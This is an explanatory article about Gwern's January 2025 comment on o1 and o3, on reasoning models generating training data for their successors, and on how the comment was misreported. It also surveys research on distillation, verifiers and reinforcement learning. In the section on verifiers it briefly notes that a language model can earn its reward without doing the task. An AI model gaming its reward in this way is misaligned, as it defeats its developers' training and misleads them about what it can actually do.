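# Gwern's January 2025 comment on o1, o3 and reasoning models that train their successors

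## What did Gwern write, and how was it read?

In mid-January 2025 the writer Gwern Branwen posted a long comment on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public debate about advanced AI. The comment was about o1 and o3, then OpenAI's newest models. Gwern argued that the main use of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor, and that companies might therefore keep their strongest models to themselves. Gwern also guessed at why people at OpenAI sounded so cheerful. Within a week, many people were retelling that guess as a forecast that superintelligence was about to arrive. Gwern added a note disowning the forecast.

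Gwern writes under a pseudonym at gwern.net and became known for arguing, early and at length, that neural networks keep improving as developers give them more computation and data. Gwern was nonetheless skeptical of OpenAI, writing in a 2024 essay on the company that it did not have much of a moat without its people, and that most of them were gone.

### Reasoning models at the start of 2025

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In those steps it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The chat models of 2023 usually began their answers straight away. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024, and began selling access to a more expensive version, o1-pro, in December. It announced o3 on 20 December, but the public could not yet use it when Gwern wrote.

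OpenAI trained these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that earned a reward, for example by reaching the right answer. A transcript is the full text of one attempt, including the intermediate steps.

Reasoning models also gave developers a new way to spend money. Running a finished model is called inference, and inference-time search means using more computation to answer a question by letting the model think longer or make more attempts. Ryan Kidd (2025), in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, reproduced OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Each doubling of the computation o1 used added about the same number of points, but the tenth doubling adds 512 times as much computation as the first.

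The scores o3 reached this way were startling for the time. Kidd listed 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours, and a rating on the programming site Codeforces that would have placed the model 175th in the world. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, o3 scored 88%, while the average paid online worker scored 75%. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle.

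Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote the post quickly to fill a gap in the programme's curriculum and published it on LessWrong on 14 January 2025. Gwern was replying to its argument about cost. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had described a scenario in which whoever trains the first human-level AI already owns enough computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, and the copies overwhelm humanity through their number and speed. Kidd argued that nobody could afford to run that many copies if the first such systems cost as much to run as o3. Kidd estimated that deploying frontier models would cost roughly 1,000 times what people had expected, and considered this mildly good news for safety. Kidd thought forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive should barely change, perhaps moving a year earlier.

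### The comment

Gwern began the reply by saying that this picture lacked a major piece, because every problem that o1 solves can become a training example for o3. When a session finally reaches the right answer, the developer can cut the dead ends and train the next model on the clean transcript. Gwern added that the business would look much the same as before from outside. The developer would still put in chips and electricity and get a smarter model three to six months later, even if nearly all the work inside the data centre is now search.

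It followed, for Gwern, that selling access to the expensive model was the odd choice. The comment expressed mild surprise that OpenAI had released o1-pro at all when it could have put the same computation into training o3. As a precedent it offered Anthropic, which had "apparently" kept a large model private and used it to train the smaller, cheaper and "strangely smart" Claude Sonnet that customers got. (Training one model to reproduce the outputs of a more capable or more expensive one is called distillation.)

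In the passage that made the comment famous, Gwern suggested that the improvement from GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, to o3 might explain why "OAers", people at OpenAI, had become almost euphoric on Twitter. Gwern compared it to the rating curves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which kept going up. Gwern wrote that there "may be a sense that they've 'broken out'", moving from work that everyone else would copy within a few years to a takeoff in which o4 or o5 would automate AI research and finish off the rest. As evidence, Gwern cited two statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In November 2024 Altman had spoken of a path on which the company's work "just keeps compounding". By January 2025 he was saying "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a human can).

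The rest of the comment was about costs. Gwern called inference-time search "a stimulant drug that juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". If searching harder were enough, Gwern argued, computers would have mastered chess in the 1960s, when they could already examine more positions than a grandmaster. Past a certain point, the searcher needs a better model to guide the search, and the search has already produced the data to train one. Altman had said in December that it would be strange to pay exponentially more for marginally better performance. Gwern suggested that the buyer might be the laboratory itself, which pays once to improve the model and keeps the improvement.

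Gwern responded directly to Kidd's figure, arguing that if deployment really costs 1,000 times more than before, that is "a reason to not deploy at all". The laboratory can keep training and distilling until a superior model costs 100 times the old price, then 10 times, then less than the old price. Outsiders might never see the models in between. Gwern did not spell this out, but the argument fairly clearly weakens Kidd's reassurance. High running costs protect people only while they last, and on Gwern's account the company paying them has both the motive and the means to reduce them.

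### Whose forecast was it?

The comment mixes things that Gwern asserted with things that Gwern supposed other people to believe, and most of the later trouble comes from running the two together. That o1's solutions train o3, and that laboratories have good reason to hold back their most expensive models, are Gwern's own claims, made with little hedging. The sense of having broken out is a guess about a mood. **The line about o4 or o5 automating AI research belongs to the guess: it describes what OpenAI's staff might believe, and Gwern did not predict it.**

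Gwern's own expectations, given in later replies in the same thread, were much more cautious. "It doesn't look like a break-out to me," Gwern wrote. Gwern predicted little far transfer, meaning that skill learned in mathematics or programming would not carry over much to quite different work such as booking plane tickets. Gwern also expected the method to tend to plateau because there would be nothing to check the answers against. Although o1 and o3 were impressive, Gwern did not see how they justified "the apparent confidence" at OpenAI.

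Gwern did not dismiss OpenAI's optimism, allowing that systems trained by reinforcement learning sometimes begin to generalise suddenly once their training is varied enough. Gwern sounded puzzled: "Is OA wrong, or do they know something I don't?" One possible answer raised in the replies was that OpenAI's staff expected to make models very good at code and mathematics first, then hand the remaining problems to automated AI researchers. If so, their optimism would depend on the forecast about o4 or o5, which would still be OpenAI's own.

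The misreading was careless, but the first version of the comment made it easy. It didn't state Gwern's own view on whether the optimism was justified, and only the opening clause of the takeoff sentence indicated that the belief was someone else's. Gwern also slips into the believers' point of view. In an aside, Gwern writes "Let DeepSeek chase their tail lights" and adds that the Chinese laboratory will lack the hardware to compete "once superintelligence research can pay for itself". It is hard to tell from the sentence alone whether this is Gwern's opinion or an impression of somebody at OpenAI.

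People in the thread mostly read the passage correctly. One posted a chart of training curves for game-playing programs and said that OpenAI's employees "may internally see that they are on the steady upward slope". Another objected that people at OpenAI were "misreading the scaling curves". The confusion arose elsewhere, among people who read the passage as an extract.

### What Gwern changed afterwards

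Gwern kept editing the comment for at least several days, and the version online now is much longer than the one that spread. Gwern added a disclaimer near the top, attributing it to "the absurd response to this comment". In it, Gwern denied that OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. Until real far transfer appeared, Gwern wrote, o1-style training might resemble reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned raw language models into helpful chatbots. It might be a trick that raises test scores once and shocks everyone before the usual slower progress resumes. Gwern ended the disclaimer with "I am trying to figure out what they think."

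Other additions strengthened the central claim. Near the start, Gwern added a sentence stressing the chain of models from GPT-4o through o1 to o3, each helping to produce the next. Another new sentence cites Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, for the point that a short search can match the performance of a model hundreds or thousands of times larger, so that training on the results of search is like training on data from a future model. Gwern also answered an objection from the thread that OpenAI had released o1-pro to collect its customers' conversations. Gwern noted that business users are exempt from training unless they opt in, so the release would not yield much.

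Gwern also added the notes on rival companies late. In one, Gwern remarked that Anthropic's people said less in public than OpenAI's and predicted something interesting from them within half a year. In another, dated 21 January, Gwern inferred from the speed and price of a new small Google model that Google probably had a larger one it was not talking about. The last update covers Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of American data centres that OpenAI and its partners announced that day. Gwern took the plan as a reason to doubt that DeepSeek would overtake the American laboratories.

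The edits make Gwern sound more confident about the training loop, but they also distance Gwern from the forecast. The disclaimer now comes before the passage that people misread, so anyone who reads only the current version will find it hard to see how they misread it.

### From LessWrong to Axios

Before Gwern wrote the comment, VentureBeat (2025) had described talk of AGI and superintelligence as reaching a "fever pitch". Sceptics were comparing OpenAI to Enron and begging journalists to stop printing everything Altman said.

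The earliest repost with a firm date is from 16 January, when the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted two sentences on a personal blog. Willison chose Gwern's claim that o1 exists to generate training data and the explanation of how a solved problem becomes a training example, and left out the remarks about euphoria, breaking out, and o4 and o5.

On Twitter, the other half of the comment spread further. According to a later reconstruction by Thane Ruthenis, a regular writer on LessWrong, some accounts that passed for OpenAI insiders were already hinting at major developments inside the company when Gwern posted. Several of them then began to imply that a newly trained model had frightened the researchers who built it. Gwern's comment went viral amid these rumours and seemed to explain how they could be true. When news broke that OpenAI had built GPT-4b micro, a specialised model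 for redesigning proteins used in stem-cell research, the same accounts added it to their story. Eventually they were promising superintelligence in "weeks, not years" from a model that OpenAI would supposedly withhold until 2026.

On Friday 17 January Brown complained publicly of "vague AI hype on social media" and wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Two days later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks, and that Altman would brief government officials behind closed doors on 30 January. It said several OpenAI staff had been telling friends that they were "both jazzed and spooked by recent progress". The article also warned that the AI world is full of hype and that investors gain from it, and it quoted Brown's complaint. Its sources were anonymous, and the executive it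 quoted on AI replacing engineers was Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

On Monday 20 January, Altman posted that "twitter hype is out of control again." He said that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the following month and had not built it, and told followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. The next day, Fortune (2025) found "more than a whiff of hype" in the Axios story. It also expressed some doubt about Altman's dislike of hype, qualifying it with "he claims".

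Press coverage of the rumours had by then picked up Gwern's comment. Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, reported for Fortune that Gwern's post had fuelled the rumours and that Gwern "claimed that OpenAI was on the edge of a breakthrough". The article then quoted the takeoff sentence from the words "broken out" onwards, introducing it with "Branwen theorized the company may have". Gwern had written that there may have been a *sense* of having broken out. Without the word "sense", a guess about morale reads as a theory about technology. Nolan's quotation also matches the unedited comment, and the article does not mention the disclaimer.

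Cyber Daily's *Altman says ‘pls chill’, asks fans to lower AGI expectations* printed the line about staff being "jazzed & spooked" as Gwern's own words and ran it straight into the sentence about AlphaGo. Axios had written "jazzed and spooked". The version with an ampersand appears in one of Gwern's edits, which includes the Axios report in a list of things Gwern was *not* relying on. The ampersand suggests that someone copied the quotation from this edit and left out the "not".

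Ruthenis wrote in a footnote at the time that people sharing the comment were distorting it. He saw a "pretty big difference" between Gwern's statement that OpenAI's staff may feel close to superintelligence and the claim in the reposts that they were close.

### How optimistic were OpenAI's staff?

Even when quoted correctly, the guess assumes that people at OpenAI were euphoric, which Ruthenis doubted. In the thread under Kidd's post, Ruthenis asked which people Gwern had in mind. The loudest accounts had offered no proof of any link with OpenAI, and one claimed that the company tolerated its leaks because the account had "dirt on several top employees". Employees whose identity anyone could confirm were either silent or, like Brown, playing down the excitement. Roon, the pseudonym of a well-known OpenAI employee, was no more excited than usual.

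In the longer reconstruction, Ruthenis considered two explanations. The accounts might belong to a new kind of attention-seeker, the AI world's equivalent of people who promote worthless cryptocurrencies, or OpenAI might have orchestrated the whole affair. Ruthenis leaned slightly towards orchestration, because Axios has a partnership with OpenAI and the rumours, the protein story and the Axios article all appeared within about three days. This evidence is thin, because trolls pick up whatever is in the news, and Ruthenis's own chronology shows them doing so with the protein model after the story broke. Ruthenis also conceded that a company about to replace the workforce would have little need to orchestrate something like this.

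Gwern answered by edit. The people meant, the revised comment explains, were Altman, roon, Brown, Ilya Sutskever, Will Bryk, Miles Brundage and an account called Apples, along with "personal communications" and what sounded like echoes from other laboratories. The edit expressly excludes three of the anonymous hype accounts by name. This disposes of the suspicion that impostors had fooled Gwern, or at least that these ones had. As evidence about OpenAI's staff, though, the list is weaker than it looks:

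- Sutskever and Brundage had both left the company during 2024.
- Bryk ran a different one, Exa, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #100*, a weekly newsletter on AI, was optimistic because he believed what people at the laboratories said.
- Brown had called o1 "a new scaling paradigm", as Nolan reported, but in the same week said that OpenAI was still early in scaling it and had not achieved superintelligence.

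The remaining sources are Altman, who expressed confidence publicly but also had a reason to impress investors; roon; and private conversations that nobody else can check.

Other observers did think that real employees were dropping hints. Zvi treated the "rumblings from technical staff at OpenAI" as a fact that needed interpreting. The newsletter quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, on how odd it was for a leading laboratory to report its progress through "vague and oracular X posts". It also quoted the pseudonymous AI researcher Janus, who ignored such posts, reasoning that people who had met something unprecedented would describe it more vividly. Zvi drew no technical conclusion from Altman's meeting in Washington either, because a new administration was taking office, o3 was about to come out, and a briefing was due anyway. Some people at OpenAI were probably in high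 spirits. It is much less clear whether they believed anything as definite as Gwern's sentence about o4 and o5, and Brown's public statements are evidence that they did not.

Ruthenis advised readers alarmed by the comment to be somewhat less alarmed, because the leaks that had seemed to confirm the potential of OpenAI's reasoning models appeared to be fake. Ruthenis still called the argument about that potential "plausible and compelling". The argument doesn't depend on anyone's mood, but on whether a model's solved problems can train a better model.

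## How could a model like o1 train a better successor?

Gwern's argument begins with a difference in cost. A model may need thousands of attempts to find one correct solution to a hard problem, but once it has found one, training another model on it is cheap. The training-data loop takes advantage of this:

1. The developer gives the current model a large set of problems and lets it attempt each one many times.
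2. A verifier picks out the successes, and the developer discards the rest. A verifier is whatever decides that an attempt is correct, such as a known answer or a program that tests code.
3. The developer may clean the successful transcripts, for example by cutting out mistakes.
4. The developer trains the next model on them.
5. The next model attempts the problems, including some that its predecessor could not solve, and the cycle repeats.

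### A toy example

If a model solves a certain type of problem once in every 1,000 attempts, its success rate, p, is 0.001. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 63% when k is 1,000. On average, it needs 1/p attempts for each solution, which is 1,000 here. If each attempt costs 10 cents, a solution costs an average of $100.

The developer then trains the next model on the winning transcripts, which makes it more likely to write similar text. A model that learned these transcripts perfectly would write each of them 1/p = 1,000 times as often as the old model did, and would never write a failure. Its success on the practice problems would prove little, because it has seen the answers. But the same methods work on similar problems, so its success rate should also rise on those it has not seen.

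Suppose the rate on those rises to 0.01. A solution now takes 100 attempts and costs $10. Another round like that brings the price down to $1. Harder problems benefit too. If the first model could solve a problem only once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts had a 0.1% chance of cracking it. After two tenfold improvements the chance is nearly 10%. (The tenfold steps are invented, and real gains might shrink from round to round.)

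All of the improvement comes from the filter. A developer who trained the next model on every attempt, failures included, would only reproduce the old model's success rate. The old model must also succeed sometimes, because if p is 0, then 1 − (1 − p)^k is 0 however large k is, and there are no successful attempts to train on. Gwern used almost the same numbers in the thread to explain why the verifier should not be too strict at first. If the developer asks only for a correct final answer, 1,000 attempts might yield one useful transcript, but requiring a flawless formal proof might yield none, which would leave nothing to start the loop with.

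### The precedent in Go

The philosopher Toby Ord described the general form of this loop a month after Gwern's comment, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers amplify a model, M0, by letting it search, which makes it better but uses much more compute. They then train a new model, M1, to predict what M0 would produce with search. M1 will be a little worse than M0 with search but better than M0 alone. They amplify M1 in the same way and repeat the process.

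DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go like this in 2017. Given a board position, its neural network estimated which moves were good and who was winning. A search program then called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, and chose better moves than the network could alone. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself with search, trained it to predict the search's choices and the winners of the games, and repeated the process. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games.

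Ord gives the final strengths as Elo ratings, a scale on which the best human players score in the low 3,000s. AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, so the network alone could play at about the level of a human professional without looking ahead. Gwern's comment emphasized this result, saying that the laboratory ends up with a model that is both superhuman and cheap to run, but the figures support a weaker claim. Removing the search lowers the rating by 2,130 points, which means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. Gwern did say that a *short* search is enough for superhuman play, but 40 days of training had still moved only part of the search's strength into the network.

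### What search can buy

Gwern referred readers to Andy Jones, who studied the tradeoff between training and search on a small budget. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, to train about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He then varied how much the models could search during a match. On a 9×9 board, models trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

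This trade-off favours training when a model has many questions to answer, because training is done once while search is repeated for every question. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, and suggested that the result arose because search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

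Jones also found that each model's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, barely rising at first, then climbing steeply, then leveling off. This is the basis for Gwern's remark that search "asymptotes hard". Some of the leveling off may come from Hex itself, since Jones's best models had reached perfect play, which nobody can beat.

Kidd's post relied on different research, including work by Charlie Snell and colleagues. Gwern objected that Snell's group assumed a fixed model and looked at its average performance across problems. Under those conditions, it is unsurprising that many attempts by a small, cheap model can beat a large one on easy problems. But a lab can train a new model whenever it likes, and Gwern thought the hardest problems would be the most valuable. His objection is fair for a company deciding what to build next, but a customer choosing between today's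 models is in the position that Snell's group studied.

Board games may still be a poor guide to language models, and even among games the results vary. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later experiments with Connect Four and Pentago found the same steady gains from extra training computation as Jones found in Hex. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero hardly improved in the later stages of their training, which doesn't fit well with Gwern's description of a rating curve that keeps going up. The same paper estimates that networks up to 100 times larger would have become stronger in the same training time, if the pattern from the smaller games holds for Go and chess.

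### Distillation or bootstrapping?

Commenters in the thread disagreed about the size of the next model. One thought "distillation" was the wrong word for what Gwern described, because it suggests a smaller model that is slightly worse than its teacher. This commenter preferred "bootstrapping", meaning using a reasoning model's best outputs to train a *larger* model, teaching that one to reason, and repeating the process. On this view, o3 was expensive because it was bigger. Another commenter was fairly sure that OpenAI had built both o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, and that o3 cost more because it searched more widely. A third pointed out that distillation can also mean reducing computation, with a model learning to predict the result of a search without running it.

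Gwern answered that the method doesn't depend on the model's size. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which each round trains a model to imitate an expert consisting of the previous model plus search. Developers usually keep training the same network because that takes less compute, but they could start a new one that is larger, smaller or of a different design. Starting fresh can help if the old network has learned flawed behavior. OpenAI changed the design of its Dota 2 bot several times during training without starting again, although Gwern noted that this had a serious drawback.

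So the disagreement was mostly about a word, though it does bear on the resources the loop needs. Ord worried that each round might need a model with many more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to absorb what the last one had found by searching. The loop might also level off after a few rounds, take too long per round, need too many rounds, or run into obstacles that take years of engineering to clear. Ord wrote that it was "not at all clear" whether the process would work for language models, and offered AlphaGo Zero only as proof that it had worked in at least one case.

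### DeepSeek's version

Evidence from a language model arrived within days. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning to it directly. For each question the model made 16 attempts. For mathematics, an attempt earned 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training method then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

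advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce attempts like that one, and a negative advantage makes it less likely. If one attempt out of 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, as in the p = 0 case from the toy example, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to get the answer. Even at p = 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups would contain a success.

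DeepSeek's model was well above that level. It scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME at the start of training and 77.9% after 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek credits the mathematics and code in the base model's original training data, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Two smaller models that DeepSeek tried first did not improve on the AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

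The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started again, using R1-Zero's transcripts. The table lists the stages, with AIME scores and Codeforces ratings.

| Version | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 1,444 |
| Dev1 | Base model trained on thousands of R1-Zero's transcripts, after filtering and rewriting | 59.0% | 1,534 |
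| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on Dev1 | 74.0% | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Base model retrained on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| R1 | Further reinforcement learning on Dev3 | 79.8% | 2,029 |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 closely resembles what Gwern described. DeepSeek had Dev2 attempt a large set of problems several times each and kept only the correct, readable attempts, which left about 600,000 reasoning transcripts. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and trained the base model on the whole set to produce Dev3. Dev3 outscored Dev2, the source of its reasoning data, by four points on the AIME and 59 on Codeforces, although the extra examples may account for some of the gain.

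The gains over the whole process were uneven. The final R1 was far better at programming than R1-Zero but only two points better on the AIME, and it scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, down from R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1 is good evidence that training on a model's successful transcripts can give another model its skill, but much weaker evidence that the gains compound, because DeepSeek went through the cycle only about twice and most of the improvement in mathematics came from the first run of reinforcement learning.

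### How little data it takes

DeepSeek also trained six small models from other developers on the same 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, and one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. GPT-4o, a far more expensive model, scored 9.3%. For a small model, training on a strong model's transcripts worked much better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored only 47.0% after DeepSeek put it through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

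This kind of training can take very few transcripts. For *s1* (2025), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples taken from Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking, and it nearly matched Gemini on the AIME. They could also raise the model's scores by forcing it to continue when it would have stopped reasoning, but the gains flattened out after about six such extensions, a limit like the one in Jones's curves. Further extensions could send the model into loops.

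*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the 1,000-example result that the ability to reason was already latent in the model. If so, training on the transcripts mostly taught the model to use that ability. That would explain why the first gains take so few examples, but it also gives some support to Gwern's later worry that o1-style training might be a trick that works once. Gwern's argument also needs a student that overtakes its teacher, whereas in all of these experiments the student learned from a stronger teacher.

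### From o3 to GPT-5

At the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a researcher said that OpenAI had used o3 "to craft a high-quality synthetic curriculum to teach GPT-5 complex topics" (The Sun, *LIVE*, 2025). The blog post *feel agi yet* (2025) identifies him as Sebastien Bubeck. He added that the company was experimenting with ways to make the most of its previous models, and that this interaction between generations "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop".

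This confirms Gwern's general claim that OpenAI would use its reasoning models to make training data, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism. Bubeck described material designed to teach, which sounds more like a textbook than a set of solved problems, and did not mention checking answers or discarding failures. Bubeck also didn't say how much of GPT-5's training data came from o3 or how much that data helped. The remarks were made at a product launch, where a company has a strong reason to make its methods sound important.

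There is less evidence for Gwern's own example, that OpenAI used o1 to train o3. Gwern stated this as fact but gave no source, and Ord could refer only to "suggestions" that OpenAI had trained o3 on many runs of o1. OpenAI's later work on GPT-5 makes the claim more plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Should the dead ends go?

Gwern suggested cutting the dead ends from a successful transcript before training on it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran related experiments in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They altered 4,618 correct transcripts from an open reasoning model in various ways and trained a 32-billion-parameter chat model on each version. Each model's score is its average over four mathematics tests.

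| Transcripts used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original chat model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Same number, all with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| A third of the steps deleted | 62.3% |
| Two-thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |

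A model trained only on the tidy solutions did worse than one with no extra training. Li and colleagues concluded that models need training examples that include errors, dead ends and recovery from them. DeepSeek's researchers similarly say that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking. Their filter removed transcripts for mixed languages and long paragraphs, but not for second thoughts. In one of their published training examples, the model stops to check whether its result is too simple and goes back over its steps.

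The order of the steps matters because a model can do only a limited amount of work for each word it writes, so on a hard problem it has to write out intermediate steps before it can reach the conclusion. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes protecting a company's transcripts from copying by moving each conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it. People can still follow the reordered text easily, but it is a bad example for a model to imitate.

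These results count against careless cleaning more than against Gwern's idea. Li's group deleted steps regardless of whether they were dead ends, which often broke the argument. Removing only the failed branches might do less harm. The student learned almost as much from transcripts with wrong answers as from correct ones because it was picking up a better reasoner's way of working. A model that learns from its own attempts has no better reasoner to copy, so filtering for correct answers becomes essential.

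Gwern was more cautious about cleaning transcripts in replies than in the original comment, and recommended leaving even rambling ones alone at first because correct ones are so hard to find. Gwern suggested that the developer return to the easier problems only when the loop is working, and then gradually demand shorter or more rigorous solutions so that the model learns to do more of the work without writing it down. The makers of the Cogito models report success with something similar. According to the news digest *OpenAI’s long-awaited GPT-5 has arrived*, they repeatedly trained the models to internalise their own reasoning, and ended up with chains of thought 60% shorter than R1's.

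## Where does the feedback come from, and does the skill spread?

The loop needs a verifier, and LGS, a commenter in the thread under *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, kept asking Gwern where it would come from. LGS's side of the exchange appears in *All of LGS's Comments + Replies*. LGS pointed out that a game of Go ends in a win or a loss, which gives training a result to learn from, but could think of only a few other tasks with a test that is both easy to run and hard to cheat. A computer can run a simple program, check a formal proof line by line, or confirm the solution to a puzzle that was hard to solve. It can't check a book summary this way, or even a mathematical proof written in English. On such tasks, a model might search for a long time and finish with something worse than its first guess.

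Other commenters suggested substitutes. One, wassname, proposed scoring a summary by how easily the book could be reconstructed from it, and scoring each step of a mathematical solution by how likely it was to lead to the right answer. LGS asked who would decide what was likely. If another model decides, LGS argued, the loop can't improve past what that model knows. Checking only the final answer doesn't remove the problem either, because somebody has to know the correct answer. LGS's example was the number of solutions to x³ + y³ + xyz = 0 modulo 17¹⁷. rStar-Math, which wassname cited as a good example of step-by-step scoring, had started by learning from a much larger model, which wassname admitted was "a little bit of a cheat".

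Another commenter, Petropolitan, expected language models to translate English proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. LGS thought this was much harder than it sounded and doubted that OpenAI was doing it. On the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate math competition, o1 had reached the right answer with a wrong proof on nearly every question, which isn't how a model trained on formal proofs would behave. Two months later, Petropolitan tried to translate a single integral with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave up. Petropolitan conceded the point but guessed that Google would solve the problem within a year or two.

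Gwern replied by advising developers to start with a lenient verifier, "let the LLMs yap" until they reach the right answer, and tighten the standards later. Gwern compared the rambling to the way game-playing programs jitter, making harmless but pointless movements. If a developer penalises the jitter too early, the program may end up doing nothing at all, because jittering also led it to new tricks by chance. Developers might later require a valid Lean proof, much as a student learns a result informally and proves it years later.

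That is sensible advice for someone who already has a verifier. LGS replied that it left open the original question of how the developer knows the final answer and who thinks of the problem. LGS suspected that o1 and o3 were "actually quite supervised", with experts writing both the questions and the answers. If so, the experts would have to keep writing harder ones. LGS gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. LGS wrote that if it turns out to be a thousand times harder than anything people can annotate, this kind of training "will never solve Riemann", however much computation a company uses.

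### Gwern's doubts and McLaughlin's

Gwern shared much of this worry, which led to the forecasts of little far transfer and an eventual plateau. AlphaZero can't cheat the rules of Go, but a language model can often find a way to earn its reward without doing the task. Gwern also noted that o1 had got worse on some benchmarks, whereas training on more data with more parameters had tended to improve everything at once. Even mathematics was only partly safe, because a proof checker can guarantee that a theorem is valid but can't distinguish a valuable theorem from "arbitrary ugly tautological nonsense of no value". Someone replied that proving tautologies would still be good practice. Gwern concluded that OpenAI was probably wrong about how far its gains would generalise, but added that mastering mathematics and code alone "would be still massive for AI progress".

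Gwern largely agreed with Aidan McLaughlin's November 2024 essay *The Problem with Reasoners*. McLaughlin had once wondered how to train a program to write philosophy essays. A teacher's grades could serve as the reward, but then the program would never surpass the teacher. OpenAI had trained o1 in domains where answers were easy to verify and hoped the skill would spread to others, but McLaughlin concluded that such models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training".

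The evidence suggested that the skill did not spread easily, but it was thin. In OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, while costing six times as much. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the smaller o1-mini only matched GPT-3.5 Turbo. When asked for a haiku, an early version of DeepSeek's R1 dropped the reasoning style it used for mathematics and got the syllables wrong. These results don't rule out transfer from better training. McLaughlin still called o1-preview a joint favourite for unfamiliar tasks, but attributed its quality there to its size.

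OpenAI's reasoning team told McLaughlin that more reinforcement learning would fix "the problem", which in the essay is that the models did not think for very long. Gwern's quotation joins this remark to an earlier passage about transfer, which makes OpenAI appear to have promised more than it did. Gwern also noted, with a "Hm...", that McLaughlin had since joined OpenAI.

Gwern thought varied training might suddenly make the models generalise, and so did not dismiss OpenAI's confidence. Systems trained by reinforcement learning on a narrow range of tasks often become superhuman specialists that fail when anything changes slightly. Gwern thought language models had got past this stage between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Nobody in the thread could say how diverse the training would have to be.

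### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Training has to create a skill before that skill can spread. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning does this. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning with checkable answers to the models they started from, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

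The trained models easily outperformed the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in every model family and on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two other trained models, chosen for their strength on the AIME, started with a lead of up to nearly 30% but also lost it as the number of attempts grew.

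An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how this can happen.

| | Success on A, per attempt | Success on B, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model eight times more accurate, but it can no longer solve a problem it used to solve. If the developer samples 16 attempts at a time, about 85% of the batches for B contain no success, so training rarely rewards the habits that B needs, while it constantly rewards other habits on A.

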